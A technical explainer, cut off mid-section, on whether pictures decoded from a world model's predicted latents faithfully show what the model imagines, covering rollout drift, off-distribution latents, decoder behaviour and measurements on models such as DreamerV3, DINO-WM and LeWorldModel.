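# Can decoded pictures of a world model's imagined futures be trusted?

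## World models, decoders and the latents they are given

A world model is a learned system that predicts how a scene will change when an agent acts in it. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from trial and reward) build them so that an agent can test possible actions in the model before taking one. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head.

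Many world models predict vectors or grids of vectors, called latents, rather than pictures. A separate network, the decoder, can turn a latent into a picture, and people look at these pictures to find out what the model predicts. The decoder has usually been trained on latents computed from real camera frames, but the latents people most want to look at are the model's own predictions, many steps past the last frame. How far the pictures can be trusted depends on how the decoder handles these predicted latents.

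### The parts, on one scene

A small simulated task called Push-T illustrates all the parts. A blue dot, the agent, moves over a flat surface and pushes a T-shaped block, which it cannot grip. The goal is given as a picture of the target arrangement. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) require both the dot and the block to match the goal, and they choose goals that the agent can reach within 25 steps. The task is hard because a slight difference in where the dot touches the block determines whether the block slides or spins.

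The encoder turns an observation into a latent. One frame of Push-T is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, about 150,000 numbers. The encoder that Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built reduces it to 192. DINO-WM keeps a grid of 14 by 14 patches with 384 numbers each, about 75,000 in all. The predictor takes a latent and an action and returns the latent for the next step. The decoder takes a latent and returns a picture, called a render. With o for an observation, a for an action, z for a latent and a hat for anything predicted:

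zₜ = enc(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)

ôₜ = dec(zₜ)

(On Push-T both models give the predictor the last three latents, which carry information about velocity, and each predicted step covers five steps of the simulator. The equations leave this out.)

The basic training of the predictor goes one step at a time. The training program encodes a real frame, applies the predictor, and penalises the distance between the result and the encoding of the frame that really came next. In use, the predictor runs on its own outputs:

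ẑ₁ = enc(o₁)

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(ẑₜ, aₜ) for t = 1, 2, 3, …

This is called free-running, and the sequence it produces is a rollout. The only change from the training equation is the hat on the right-hand side, which means that the predictor takes its own previous output as input. The third latent is pred(pred(enc(o₁), a₁), a₂), so the model receives one camera frame at the start and only actions after that.

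A planner uses rollouts to choose actions. It encodes the goal picture into a latent g and searches for the action sequence that minimizes ‖ẑₙ − g‖², where ẑₙ is the last predicted latent. On Push-T, Maes and colleagues draw 300 candidate sequences, keep the best 30, draw new ones around those, and repeat for up to 30 rounds. One plan can therefore take up to 9,000 rollouts, and the planner doesn't need to decode any of them into pictures.

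### Two ways to come by a decoder

In the Dreamer family of agents, the decoder is usually trained together with the world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third generation, DreamerV3. Its latent consists of a memory h, which a recurrent network updates from the previous latent and action, and a random part z. The encoder draws z from a distribution q(z | h, x) that depends on the current image x, while the predictor draws z from p(z | h), without the image. The Dreamer papers call the encoder's latent a posterior and the predictor's a prior. "Encoded latent" and "imagined latent" are plainer names that also fit other families.

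In DreamerV3, the decoder's loss is −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ), with zₜ drawn from the encoder. This loss also trains the encoder, so what the latent holds depends partly on what helps reconstruct the frame. Another term pulls the predictor's distribution towards the encoder's, but only until the divergence between them falls below one nat (about 1.44 bits). No term scores pictures decoded from the predictor's own samples. Once the world model can predict, the networks that choose and evaluate actions learn from imagined latents, without decoded pictures.

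Joint-embedding models drop reconstruction altogether. Their predictor learns to match the encoder's output for the next frame, and Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, define a world model as the encoder and predictor alone. DINO-WM borrows a frozen image encoder, DINOv2, which other researchers had trained on a large collection of pictures. LeWorldModel trains its encoder and predictor together, with an extra term that stops the encoder from giving every frame the same latent. Anyone who wants pictures from such a model trains a decoder separately. Zhou and colleagues label theirs "optional for visualization" and fit it by minimising

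‖dec(enc(oₜ)) − oₜ‖²

over recorded frames. The predictor appears nowhere in that expression. This is a post hoc decoder, and keeping it apart has a practical motive. When Zhou and colleagues let the decoder's error train the predictor as well, success on Push-T fell from 0.92 to 0.80. That is one comparison on one task, though it does explain why designers of these models might prefer a decoder that cannot touch the rest.

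A post hoc decoder can be trained on data from outside the task. Terver and colleagues trained one decoder per encoder on a separate video collection, so when these decoders draw a robot's predicted future, the scenes are unfamiliar and the latents come from the predictor instead of the encoder. A model's family does not strictly determine how its decoder is trained. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) covers Dreamer variants without reconstruction, whose decoder was trained independently for visualisation and passed no gradients to the world model.

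Each arrangement has a drawback for someone interpreting the pictures. A joint decoder shapes the latents it draws, so it is part of the model being inspected. A post hoc decoder leaves the model unchanged, but nothing in training required the latents to contain everything a picture has to show. If the encoder has discarded the colour of the floor, for example, the decoder must still give the floor a colour, and it will use one that was typical in its training data.

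### Why people decode at all

These models produce no words, and a person can't tell where the block is about to go from a latent of 192 numbers without units or labels. One alternative is to use a probe, a small network trained to recover a single known quantity from a latent. Maes and colleagues use probes to recover the block's position and angle from encoded latents, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.990. But a probe recovers only the quantity it was trained on. If the dot passes through the block in a rollout, a probe for the block's angle will still return an angle and won't reveal the error.

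A decoded picture shows the whole scene, including faults nobody thought to test for, and people can read it without training. It is also easy to trust too much, because a decoder returns a picture for any vector of the right size.

### Encoded, imagined and edited latents

An encoded latent comes from a real observation, and ordinary decoder training covers only this kind. An imagined latent comes from the predictor, without the matching observation. An edited latent is one that a person or an algorithm has changed directly, for example by adding a vector meant to turn the block by 30 degrees and leave everything else alone. The baseline in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) is a partial exception for imagined latents, because its decoder learns from predictions one step past an observation, but no further. The paper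 tries to improve on this baseline by decoding rollouts during training.

Most of the pictures that papers print are decoded from imagined latents, though the decoder was trained on latents encoded from images. For example, Hafner and colleagues illustrate DreamerV3 with videos in which the model receives 5 images and then predicts 45 frames with no further images. All 45 frames are decoded from imagined latents.

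Researchers saw early that they could train on such latents. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, the agent from which the Dreamer line descends. PlaNet's standard objective decodes the encoded latent at every step. The paper also describes observation overshooting, an idea it credits to Amos and colleagues, which decodes every multi-step prediction as well and penalises each picture's error. PlaNet trained on sequences of 50 frames, so decoding every prediction from every starting frame would add 1,225 pictures to the 50 that the standard objective needs. The paper calls the method "typically too expensive in image domains". It proposes latent overshooting instead, which compares multi-step predictions directly with encoded latents and generates no extra pictures, though the final agent did not need this either.

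So the objection to observation overshooting was that it took too much computation, not that decoders had been found to work well on imagined latents. PlaNet's designers wanted better predictions for planning and were not particularly interested in whether a person could rely on the decoded pictures. According to Shah and Shrestha, the later Dreamer papers did not return to the idea.

### Accuracy and fidelity

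Suppose the dot pushes the block for ten steps and the block ends up at the left edge of the surface. The predictor underestimates the push, so the rollout ends in a latent that represents a block in the middle, and the decoder draws it there. The picture is wrong about where the block ends up, but it accurately shows the prediction that the planner will use. The planner will choose actions suited to a block in the middle, and someone watching the render could anticipate that mistake.

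Accuracy is how well a render matches what happened. Fidelity is how well it matches what the latent represents to the model's own predictor, reward estimate or planner. In the example, fidelity is high and accuracy is low. The reverse can also happen. A decoder trained mostly on pictures of blocks at the left edge might draw one there, and the render would be accurate by luck while hiding the error that is about to spoil the plan.

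Accuracy is much easier to measure than faithfulness, since a camera or a simulator supplies the true frame. Zhou and colleagues compare decoded rollouts with real frames using LPIPS, a measure of visual difference (lower is better). They report 0.007 for DINO-WM on Push-T, against 0.039 to 0.063 for versions built on other encoders. The score covers the predictor and the decoder together, so a bad score doesn't show which of them failed, though a good one is evidence that both work, at least on the futures tested. Of the thousands of rollouts behind a plan, the agent acts out at most one, and outside a simulator the others have no true frames to be compared with. The useful question about their renders is therefore whether they are faithful to the latent. There is no reference picture for that, so the evidence has to come from what the rest of the model does with the latent.

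### Two separate faults

An imagined latent can go wrong in two ways that call for different remedies. A wrong-state latent looks like an ordinary encoded latent but represents a state other than the one that would occur. The block in the middle of the surface was an example. An off-distribution latent is unlike any that the encoder produces from real observations.

The latent space has plenty of room for off-distribution latents. Five numbers determine a still frame of Push-T: two for the dot's position, two for the block's position and one for the block's angle. The encoded latents of such frames therefore occupy a very thin part of a space with 192 dimensions, let alone one with 75,000. Terver and colleagues call this part the encoder manifold and describe long rollouts as drifting off it.

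A toy example shows the difference. Suppose a pin through the block's centre lets it turn but not slide, and the encoder maps its angle θ to (cos θ, sin θ). The encoded latents then form a circle of radius 1. Suppose also that the block actually comes to rest at 0 degrees, which is the goal, so the correct latent is (1, 0). If a rollout ends at (0.6, 0.8), its latent is wrong-state because it lies on the circle but at the wrong angle, about 53 degrees. The decoder was trained on latents like this one and should draw a crisp T turned by 53 degrees. That picture would be faithful to the latent but inaccurate about the block. The error comes from the predictor, so improving the decoder would not fix it.

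A rollout that ends at (1.89, 0) matches no angle, so it is off-distribution, and training did not determine what the decoder draws there. One decoder might smear the block, while another might respond only to the vector's direction and draw a perfect T at 0 degrees, with the goal apparently reached. But the planner scores rollouts by their distance from the goal latent, and (1.89, 0) is about 0.89 away, the same as (0.6, 0.8), so it would score the two as equally bad. The picture of success would happen to be accurate, but it would be unfaithful to the distance that determines what the agent does next.

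Drift is the distance between an imagined latent and the encoded latent of what really happened. In the toy example, both faults produce the same drift, so drift alone doesn't show whether the imagined latent resembles those the decoder was trained on. A latent can also have both faults at once, being off the circle and at the wrong angle.

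## Mathematical analysis: why rollouts drift and what a decoder does with unfamiliar latents

A rollout's drift by step 50 depends on the size of the error the predictor makes in one step and on how much later steps amplify or shrink that error. A short derivation gives an upper bound on the drift.

### How one-step errors add up

Let eₖ = ‖ẑₖ − zₖ‖ be the drift after k predicted steps. A rollout starts from a real frame, so e₀ = 0. Let ε be the largest error the predictor makes in one step from a correct latent. Let L be the predictor's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two latents that receive the same action.

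The derivation uses one extra latent, pred(zₖ, aₖ), which is what the predictor would have returned had it started from the correct latent. Going by way of it can't be shorter than going straight:

‖ẑₖ₊₁ − zₖ₊₁‖ ≤ ‖pred(ẑₖ, aₖ) − pred(zₖ, aₖ)‖ + ‖pred(zₖ, aₖ) − zₖ₊₁‖

The old error, stretched by at most L, bounds the first distance on the right. The second distance is a fresh one-step error, at most ε. So

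eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + ε

and, starting from zero,

eₖ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

For ε = 0.01 the ceiling comes out as follows.

| L | after 10 steps | after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

The three predictions are similar after ten steps, but after fifty the upper bound for L = 1.1 is more than a hundred times the one for L = 0.9. In the pinned-block example, the encoded latents form a circle of radius 1, so no two are more than 2 apart, and an upper bound of 11.6 rules out none of them.

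*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves the bound for random dynamics, generalising a result for deterministic dynamics from *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, 2015). It also shows that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models, meaning that errors can grow that fast. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the approximate form εLᴴ/(L − 1) for a rollout of H steps, and warns that the constants depend on the assumptions and the distance measure.

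A toy car shows the effect in real data. Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues, in *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, fitted a linear model to recordings of a slot car, whose position on the track they expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Ordinary one-step fitting produced a model in which errors in the most sensitive direction grow by a factor of 1.0122 per step. Retraining on the model's own rollouts, with the recorded positions as targets, brought the factor down to 0.9986. At 50 steps the two models had almost the same typical error, 0.0125 and 0.0120. At 300 steps the errors were 0.541 and 0.029. (1.0122 to the power 300 is about 38.)

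For most scenes, designers cannot make L less than 1 and keep the predictor accurate. Suppose two Push-T scenes differ only in where the block lies, and the dot moves about without touching it. The block stays put in both, so the correct latents should stay as far apart as they were. A predictor with L = 0.9 shrinks the distance between them by a tenth at every step, leaving half a percent of it after 50 steps. By then the predicted latents barely depend on where the block was. If d is the distance between the two correct latents, the triangle inequality gives d ≤ 0.9d + 2ε, so with ε = 0.01 they can be at most 0.2 apart. A predictor can therefore have both L = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 only if all such scenes have latents within 0.2 of each other. In that case the error ceiling of 0.10, which looks small, is half the width of the whole set. An accurate predictor needs an L of about 1 when nothing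 touches the block, and more than 1 at the moment of contact, when small differences grow.

Designers can discourage needless stretching. In *Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models*, Fang, Du and colleagues (2025) derived a related bound for Dreamer-type models. In their bound, the error enters with the first latent and grows with the horizon and with the norm of the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives, a local counterpart of L). They added a small penalty on that norm to the training loss. On a simulated walking task with artificial zero-drift noise in the encoder, the agent with the penalty earned a reward of 966 after 600,000 steps, compared with 43 for the agent without it. Reward is only an indirect measure of how far the latents drifted.

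### Does the one-step error stay small?

The derivation requires ε to be small along the whole real future, but training measures one-step error only on recorded data. It also requires L to hold for every pair of correct and imagined latents, even when the imagined one is unusual. Asadi and colleagues explicitly require the model to be accurate to within ε at every state and for every action.

Their proof also works with L taken from the real dynamics and ε measured at the imagined states. This doesn't remove the difficulty, because a predictor that behaves erratically on unfamiliar latents will then have a large ε instead of a large L. In a latent world model, one-step error is also undefined at off-distribution latents, because they represent no scene and so have no correct next latent to compare the prediction with.

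*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) gives an example in which one-step error is almost useless as a guide to rollout quality. In a small video game, a spaceship fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves back and forth. When a bullseye is in the centre, a single image doesn't show which way it is moving. The model predicts each pixel from the current image alone, so it can't get the bullseyes right, though it can predict everything else perfectly. The version with the lowest possible one-step error produces a slightly wrong second image, unlike any in the game. Its predictions from that image are worse, and within a few steps whole targets vanish. Another version makes the same one-step errors on real images, so a test on recorded frames would give both the same score. But this version makes sensible predictions from its own faulty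 images, and its rollouts stay coherent.

Language researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) attribute it to early mistakes that lead a model into states not covered in training. They trained a network to caption photographs word by word, and gradually replaced the true previous words in its training input with its own guesses. Its score for overlap with human captions rose from 28.8 to 30.6. Using only its own guesses from the start lowered the score to 11.2.

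In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) measured how fast ordinary state predictors lose accuracy away from their training data. They trained a model on data from one policy (a rule for choosing actions) and tested it, without retraining, on increasingly different policies. The error rose with the difference between the policies, but more slowly when the model had more training data, so extra data improved accuracy on nearby distributions as well as on the training distribution. The paper also shows why worst-case bounds should not be taken literally. Its first bound implied that the best rollout length was zero, but a bound using the measured growth of error favoured short rollouts, provided the model's error was low enough.

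Such measurements don't help if the agent goes somewhere new. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) bounds an agent's loss by its training error times a mismatch factor. This factor is the largest ratio of how often the agent visits a situation to how often the training data contain it. If the block is in a corner in 1 percent of the data and in 40 percent of the situations the agent visits, the factor is at least 40. If the block is never in a corner in the data, the factor has no upper limit.

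The recursion explains how drift can grow, but it is a poor way to predict how much a given model will drift. That would require knowing ε and L on unfamiliar latents, and we can't infer either from a low training loss.

### Averaging over futures

A rollout can leave the set of encoded latents in one step, even when the predictor has reached the lowest loss it can achieve, so drift from the truth isn't always as gradual as the recursion suggests.

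Go back to the pinned block, and suppose that the model's information leaves two futures equally likely: the block ends at 0 degrees, with latent (1, 0), or at 180 degrees, with latent (−1, 0). If the predictor outputs (x, y), its expected squared error is

½[(x − 1)² + y²] + ½[(x + 1)² + y²] = x² + y² + 1

The minimum is at (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which matches no angle. Always predicting (1, 0) would be right half the time, but its average loss would be 2 instead of 1. More training would only bring the predictor closer to the centre.

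The same holds generally, because the output that minimises expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes. *Towards a Simple Approach to Multi-step Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes deterministic predictors as learning the expected next state. The less uncertain the turn, the closer the mean is to the circle. If the block may turn 10 degrees either way with equal probability, the mean is (0.985, 0), barely inside the circle. For 60 degrees either way, it is (0.5, 0).

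The world needn't be random for this to happen. Talvitie's bullseyes follow a fixed rule, and the uncertainty comes from what a single image leaves out. A Push-T latent that records the point of contact too coarsely would have the same effect. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) had to calibrate its detector for faulty latents against known-correct predictions, because even the correct outputs of predictors trained by regression are slightly atypical.

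A predictor that draws a sample, as Dreamer's does, can pick one of the futures instead of their average. This helps, but sampling can also go wrong. Suppose a latent contains two switches, and in every real scene they are both on or both off. If a predictor samples each switch separately, with even odds, then half the time it will return one on and the other off, which never occurs in a real scene. Talvitie's game model, which predicts pixel by pixel, has the same weakness.

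Research on variational autoencoders (VAEs) describes another source of unfamiliar latents. A VAE is an encoder and decoder trained together. The encoder turns each picture into a probability distribution over latents, and a penalty pulls these distributions towards a fixed one, the prior. The encoded latents never match the prior perfectly. *Matching aggregate posteriors in the variational autoencoder* (2023) describes the resulting holes, regions to which the prior gives high probability but where few encoded latents lie. In Dreamer, the predictor's distribution serves as the prior, and it can stay up to one nat away from the encoder's. For two bell curves of equal width, one nat corresponds to a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations between their centres. Dreamer's latents are categorical, so this figure gives only a sense of scale, but the gap is not negligible.

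Random futures also complicate the obvious fix of training on rollouts. In Talvitie's example, a coin is flipped once and then stays as it landed. If a perfect model samples tails and the real coin shows heads, a loss that compares the two penalises the model even though its sample was valid. A decoder trained on such pairs would have to draw heads from a latent that represents tails.

### A decoder small enough to solve by hand

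Suppose all encoded latents lie on a line: they have the form (t, 0), with t spread evenly between −1 and 1. A picture has two pixels. Measure their brightness from mid-grey, so that 1 is white and −1 black, and let the real picture for t be (t, −t). As t rises, the left pixel gets lighter and the right one darker. The decoder is linear:

dec(z₁, z₂) = u·z₁ + w·z₂

Here u and w are pairs of weights, one weight for each pixel. On an encoded latent z₂ is 0, so w drops out and the average squared error is

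⅓‖u − (1, −1)‖²

(The ⅓ is the average of t².) Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of this loss. For u the slope is ⅔(u − (1, −1)). With a step size of 0.1, the distance between u and its target shrinks by a fifteenth at every step and is a thousandth of its original size after 100 steps. For w the slope is exactly zero at every step and for every training picture, so w keeps its initial value throughout training.

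Now give the trained decoder the off-distribution latent (0.5, 2).

| Starting value of w | Render | What a viewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | the ordinary picture for t = 0.5 |
| (0.1, 0.4) | (0.7, 0.3) | two light pixels, which no real frame has |
| (0.2, −0.2) | (0.9, −0.9) | the ordinary picture for t = 0.9 |

When w is zero, the decoder ignores the second coordinate and draws a clean picture. When w has a random value, the decoder usually adds a visible disturbance. In the last row, the disturbance lies along the direction in which real pictures vary, so the decoder turns an unfamiliar latent into a flawless picture of a different state. All three decoders have zero training loss, so the loss on encoded latents does not determine what a decoder draws off the line.

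In a picture of 150,000 numbers, a random w would almost never line up with the few directions in which real pictures vary, so it would mostly show up as noise. But common training practices push w towards zero. Weight decay does this directly by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. If it removes a thousandth of each weight per step, less than 1 percent of w remains after 5,000 steps. The decoder then renders unfamiliar latents cleanly, as a side effect of a setting chosen for other reasons.

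Noise in the latents has a similar effect. If z₂ varies at random with variance s², independently of t, the loss gains a term s²‖w‖², and training now drives w to zero. *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models* (Dai and Wipf, 2019) shows that VAE training produces this effect by itself. Near its optimum, a VAE keeps only as many low-noise dimensions as it needs to reconstruct the pictures and fills the rest with noise, which the decoder learns to ignore. A regular autoencoder does not fill its spare dimensions with noise. A post hoc decoder like DINO-WM's, fitted to encodings without added noise, is closer to the original example. A Dreamer decoder trains on sampled latents, so it should have some of the VAE's insensitivity to spare dimensions.

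The layers of a real decoder share weights, so training on encoded latents also changes how it decodes other latents, in ways that are hard to predict. Real encodings also don't lie exactly on a line. If z₂ had random jitter with a standard deviation of 0.01, w would receive a gradient, but it would lose only 0.2 percent of its size over the 100 steps that settle u. Wider latents should make the problem worse, and Shah and Shrestha argue that they have more directions on which the decoder is never trained.

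Some decoders also estimate their own uncertainty, which could in principle serve as a warning. In *Latent Space Oddity*, Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017) examined this estimate in VAEs. They argue that a decoder can't be expected to produce useful pictures far from the training latents, but should at least output a high variance there. In their two-dimensional illustration, the standard variance network's output was sometimes high and sometimes low away from the data. The network had learned variances only where there were data, so it had the same limitation as w. The paper proposes a network whose confidence falls to almost zero with distance from the encoded training latents. Many world-model decoders, including DINO-WM's, are trained on plain squared error and have no variance output to correct.

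### Errors along the encoded latents and errors away from them

For an imagined latent ẑ, let m be the nearest encoded latent and z the correct one. The error splits into two pieces:

ẑ − z = (m − z) + (ẑ − m)

The piece m − z runs along the set of encoded latents and is an error in the state. The piece ẑ − m leads away from the set and makes the latent off-distribution. On the pinned block's circle, if the correct latent is (1, 0) and a rollout ends at (0.9, 1.2), the nearest encoded latent is (0.6, 0.8). The state is then wrong by 53 degrees, and the latent is also 0.5 off the circle. At (0, 0), the average of two opposite futures, every point of the circle is equally near, so the split is not unique and the latent can't be matched to a single state.

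Alrasheed and colleagues use a split of this kind and conclude that a method for repairing latents can correct only the part of the displacement that leads away from the set. A latent displaced along the set represents a valid alternative future and can't be identified as wrong from the latent alone. Their set is narrower than the one used here because it contains only states reachable from the current state. If a block jumps across the table in one step, the resulting latent is ordinary but lies outside their set, and a test that also uses the previous latent could detect the jump.

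The two parts can grow at different rates, which a single L conceals. Give the linear example a predictor too, and suppose the scene is at rest, so that t should stay as it is. The predictor is a 2 by 2 matrix:

next z₁ = z₁ + b·z₂

next z₂ = c·z₂

Training on latents (t, 0) fixes the coefficients of z₁ but leaves b and c unchanged, for the same reason that it doesn't change w. Suppose each step also adds a stray 0.01 to z₂. If c = 0.8, the accumulated error levels off at 0.05. If c = 1.1, it reaches 11.6 after 50 steps. Both predictors have the same one-step training loss on encoded latents, but only the first keeps its rollouts near the line. Venkatraman and colleagues describe the same problem with a pendulum, where a model that predicts its coordinates can place it off the circle its rod allows.

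The coefficient b matters for anyone reading the pictures because it lets a part of the latent that is missing from one picture affect the next. Suppose b = 0.5 and the decoder has w = 0. The latents (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.4) then have identical renders. One step later, the predictor has moved them to t = 0.5 and t = 0.7, so their renders differ.

### Why a clean render does not certify the latent

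With these examples in hand, the argument against trusting a clean render can be set out in four premises.

1. A decoder returns a picture for every vector of the right size, including vectors that no real observation produces.
2. Many latents can share one picture, or have pictures too alike for a viewer to tell apart.
3. Some of the latents that share a clean picture are off-distribution.
4. The predictor and the planner work on the whole latent, including whatever the picture leaves out.

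A clean picture can therefore come from an off-distribution latent, and such a latent may lead the model to predict and choose differently from what the picture suggests. A good decoder also draws a clean picture from a latent that represents the wrong state.

The first premise is a fact about functions, and the fourth follows from how these systems run. The second is less secure than it may sound. A LeWorldModel latent has 192 numbers and a Push-T frame has about 150,000, so every latent could have its own picture. Whether latents share pictures depends on the decoder. They do when w is zero, and Dai and Wipf's analysis gives a reason to expect this of VAEs, at least in the spare dimensions. If w is random, different latents produce different pictures, and the viewer sees noise.

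A decoder with a narrow output range satisfies the second and third premises together. An extreme example would be a decoder that returns the training picture whose encoded latent is closest to the input. It would produce a flawless picture for any input. No one builds decoders quite like that, but a network that has learned to assemble pictures only from a clean background, one dot and one T would come close. If all its outputs were ordinary Push-T frames, which five numbers describe, a typical frame would correspond to a 187-dimensional family of latents. A plausible picture therefore reveals less about the latent when the decoder is better at always producing plausible pictures.

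Renders still have some value as evidence. Suppose a decoder draws clean pictures for 99 percent of ordinary latents and 95 percent of off-distribution ones, and that beforehand the two kinds are equally likely. A clean picture then raises the probability that the latent is ordinary from 50 to 51 percent. If the decoder drew clean pictures for only 20 percent of off-distribution latents, a clean picture would raise that probability to 83 percent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often the decoder draws clean pictures for off-distribution latents, which has to be measured in experiments on the particular decoder. In both cases, a smeared picture is stronger evidence that a latent is off-distribution. It can also mislead, because a decoder with a random w adds noise for a coordinate that the predictor may not use.

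### How far smoothness helps

The best reply is that decoders are smooth, and smooth functions behave well near their training data. It can be made precise. Let D be the decoder's Lipschitz constant and r its ordinary error on the encoded real frame. Then the render of an imagined latent differs from the real frame o by

‖dec(ẑₖ) − oₖ‖ ≤ D·eₖ + r

The same reasoning works if we replace the correct latent with m, the nearest encoded latent, so the render of ẑ is within D·‖ẑ − m‖ of the render of m. If a rollout has strayed only a little from the encoded latents, its picture is nearly the same as that of the nearest encoded state. This is a good reason to take pictures from short rollouts seriously. Janner and colleagues found that networks trained on more data also generalise better to nearby conditions, which gives some indirect support, although they tested predictors and not decoders.

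The reply does not apply to the latent itself. Smoothness guarantees that a small departure from the set changes the picture only a little, so the picture will hardly show the departure. In the linear example, the decoder with w = 0 is the smoothest of the three, and its renders reveal the least. But a predictor or planner that is sensitive to the second coordinate will still respond to it.

The guarantee also weakens with distance. For D = 1, a drift of 0.1 can change the picture by at most 0.1, but a drift of 11.6 permits any picture. Shah and Shrestha measured long rollouts that went that far in relative terms, ending about as far from the correct latents as two unrelated states are from each other. But as the pinned block showed, we can't tell from drift alone whether a latent has left the set. Whether smoothness protects a given render depends on ‖ẑ − m‖, the distance to the nearest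 encoded latent.

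## Measurements of imagined latents against encoded ones

Researchers can compare imagined latents with encoded ones without changing the trained model. They encode a recorded sequence, run the predictor on its own outputs from the same start with the same actions, and compare the two sets of latents. Some studies measure how far each imagined latent drifts from the encoded latent at the same time step. Others compare the overall distributions of imagined and encoded latents, without pairing them. A probe can also test whether the imagined latents retain a particular fact, such as the presence of an obstacle.

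### What drift cannot tell apart

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) measured drift in DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2. TD-MPC2 learns its latents from rewards and never reconstructs pictures. They trained each model four times on each of three simple simulated tasks. Their score, R², is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average latent. On a task where a cart must swing up a pole, the image-based versions scored 0.97 (LeWorldModel), 0.64 (DreamerV3) and 0.30 (TD-MPC2) after ten steps. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 still earned high rewards, while LeWorldModel failed the task.

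A low R² doesn't show whether the model produced an off-distribution latent or an ordinary one that is wrong. On the pinned block's circle, a predictor that always returns the centre, which is the average latent, has an R² of 0. One that returns a random point on the circle has twice the squared error, so its R² is −1. The centre is off-distribution, but it scores better than ordinary latents that are usually wrong about the angle. The distances that Shah and Shrestha report have the same ambiguity.

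DreamerV3 samples its predicted latents, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider computed its score by averaging 500 rollouts and comparing the average with the encoded latent. Averaging lowers the expected error, but the agent never acts on the average, and nobody would normally decode it.

Imagined latents can even differ greatly from encoded ones without harming the planner. *VPFlow* (2026) describes a predictor that learns to produce latents with the right value, an estimate of how well the agent is placed to reach its goal, but isn't required to match the encoder's latents. In a simulated maze, the imagined latents left the region of the encoded trajectories, and the agent could still reach the goal. They were further from the observed latents than those of a conventionally trained predictor, but closer in value. This evidence consists of plots of individual rollouts, but it shows how a decoder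 could receive unfamiliar latents from a model that plans well.

Alrasheed and colleagues decoded a maze rollout from DINO-WM that shows the opposite case. By step 17, the imagined agent was in a part of the maze that the real one never visited, though the latent was still plausible. They also found that the error was concentrated in a few places. The most suspicious fifth of the image patches held about a third of the error after one step and over 80 percent in long rollouts. A picture can therefore get the only moving object wrong even when nearly all of the scene is correct.

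### The shape of the whole cloud

*LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) started rollouts from many different frames and checked whether the imagined latents were as spread out as the encoded latents of the true frames at the same step. It tested two ordinary predictors, a plain network and the transformer design from LeWorldModel, which used the same type of encoder and trained on eight-step rollouts. With both predictors, the imagined latents were less spread out than the encoded ones on all five simulated systems. For a mass on a spring, after 50 steps, imagined latents from different starts were 0.73 times as far apart as the encoded ones with the plain network, and 0.83 times with the transformer. Training on short rollouts barely penalises this shrinkage, because a predictor that shrinks distances by 1 percent per step still keeps 92 percent of the original distance after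 8 steps, but 60 percent after 50.

Whether a shrunken cloud of latents is off-distribution depends on the shape of the encoded set. If a pendulum's angles form a circle, shrinking the latents evenly moves them inside it, where the encoder puts no frames. But a mass on a spring can swing with any amplitude up to some maximum, so its states fill a disc, and the shrunken latents could be ordinary ones that represent a smaller swing. The probe errors fit this reading, because underestimated amplitude accounted for 79 and 83 percent of the two predictors' position error on the spring. A decoder could draw all those frames sharply, and the viewer would see a frictionless spring gradually losing energy.

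LeWorldModel behaved differently when it ran on its own latents. Yalovetzky and colleagues report that its predictions kept the true spread but no longer matched the true state, as we would expect of wrong-state latents. Statistics over a set of latents can't confirm that any single one is of this kind, though. If half of the latents lie at a distance of 0.5 from the circle's centre and half at 1.3, the spread is almost exactly right but none of the latents are on the circle.

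### Rollouts that return to the wrong place

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed measurements of the Dreamer family. It covers recurrent state-space models, the design behind PlaNet and Dreamer. The four tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a simulated cheetah, hopper and walker move, with five training runs per task, each using a different random seed. Models with continuous random parts and models with categorical ones behaved similarly.

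For each model, Berger and colleagues also trained an ensemble of five small networks to predict the next encoded latent. The predictions of such networks tend to be similar where training data was plentiful and to differ elsewhere, so their disagreement is a rough measure of how unfamiliar a latent is. For each run, they picked the ten starting latents with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. They then ran ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps from each, with the trained policy choosing the actions.

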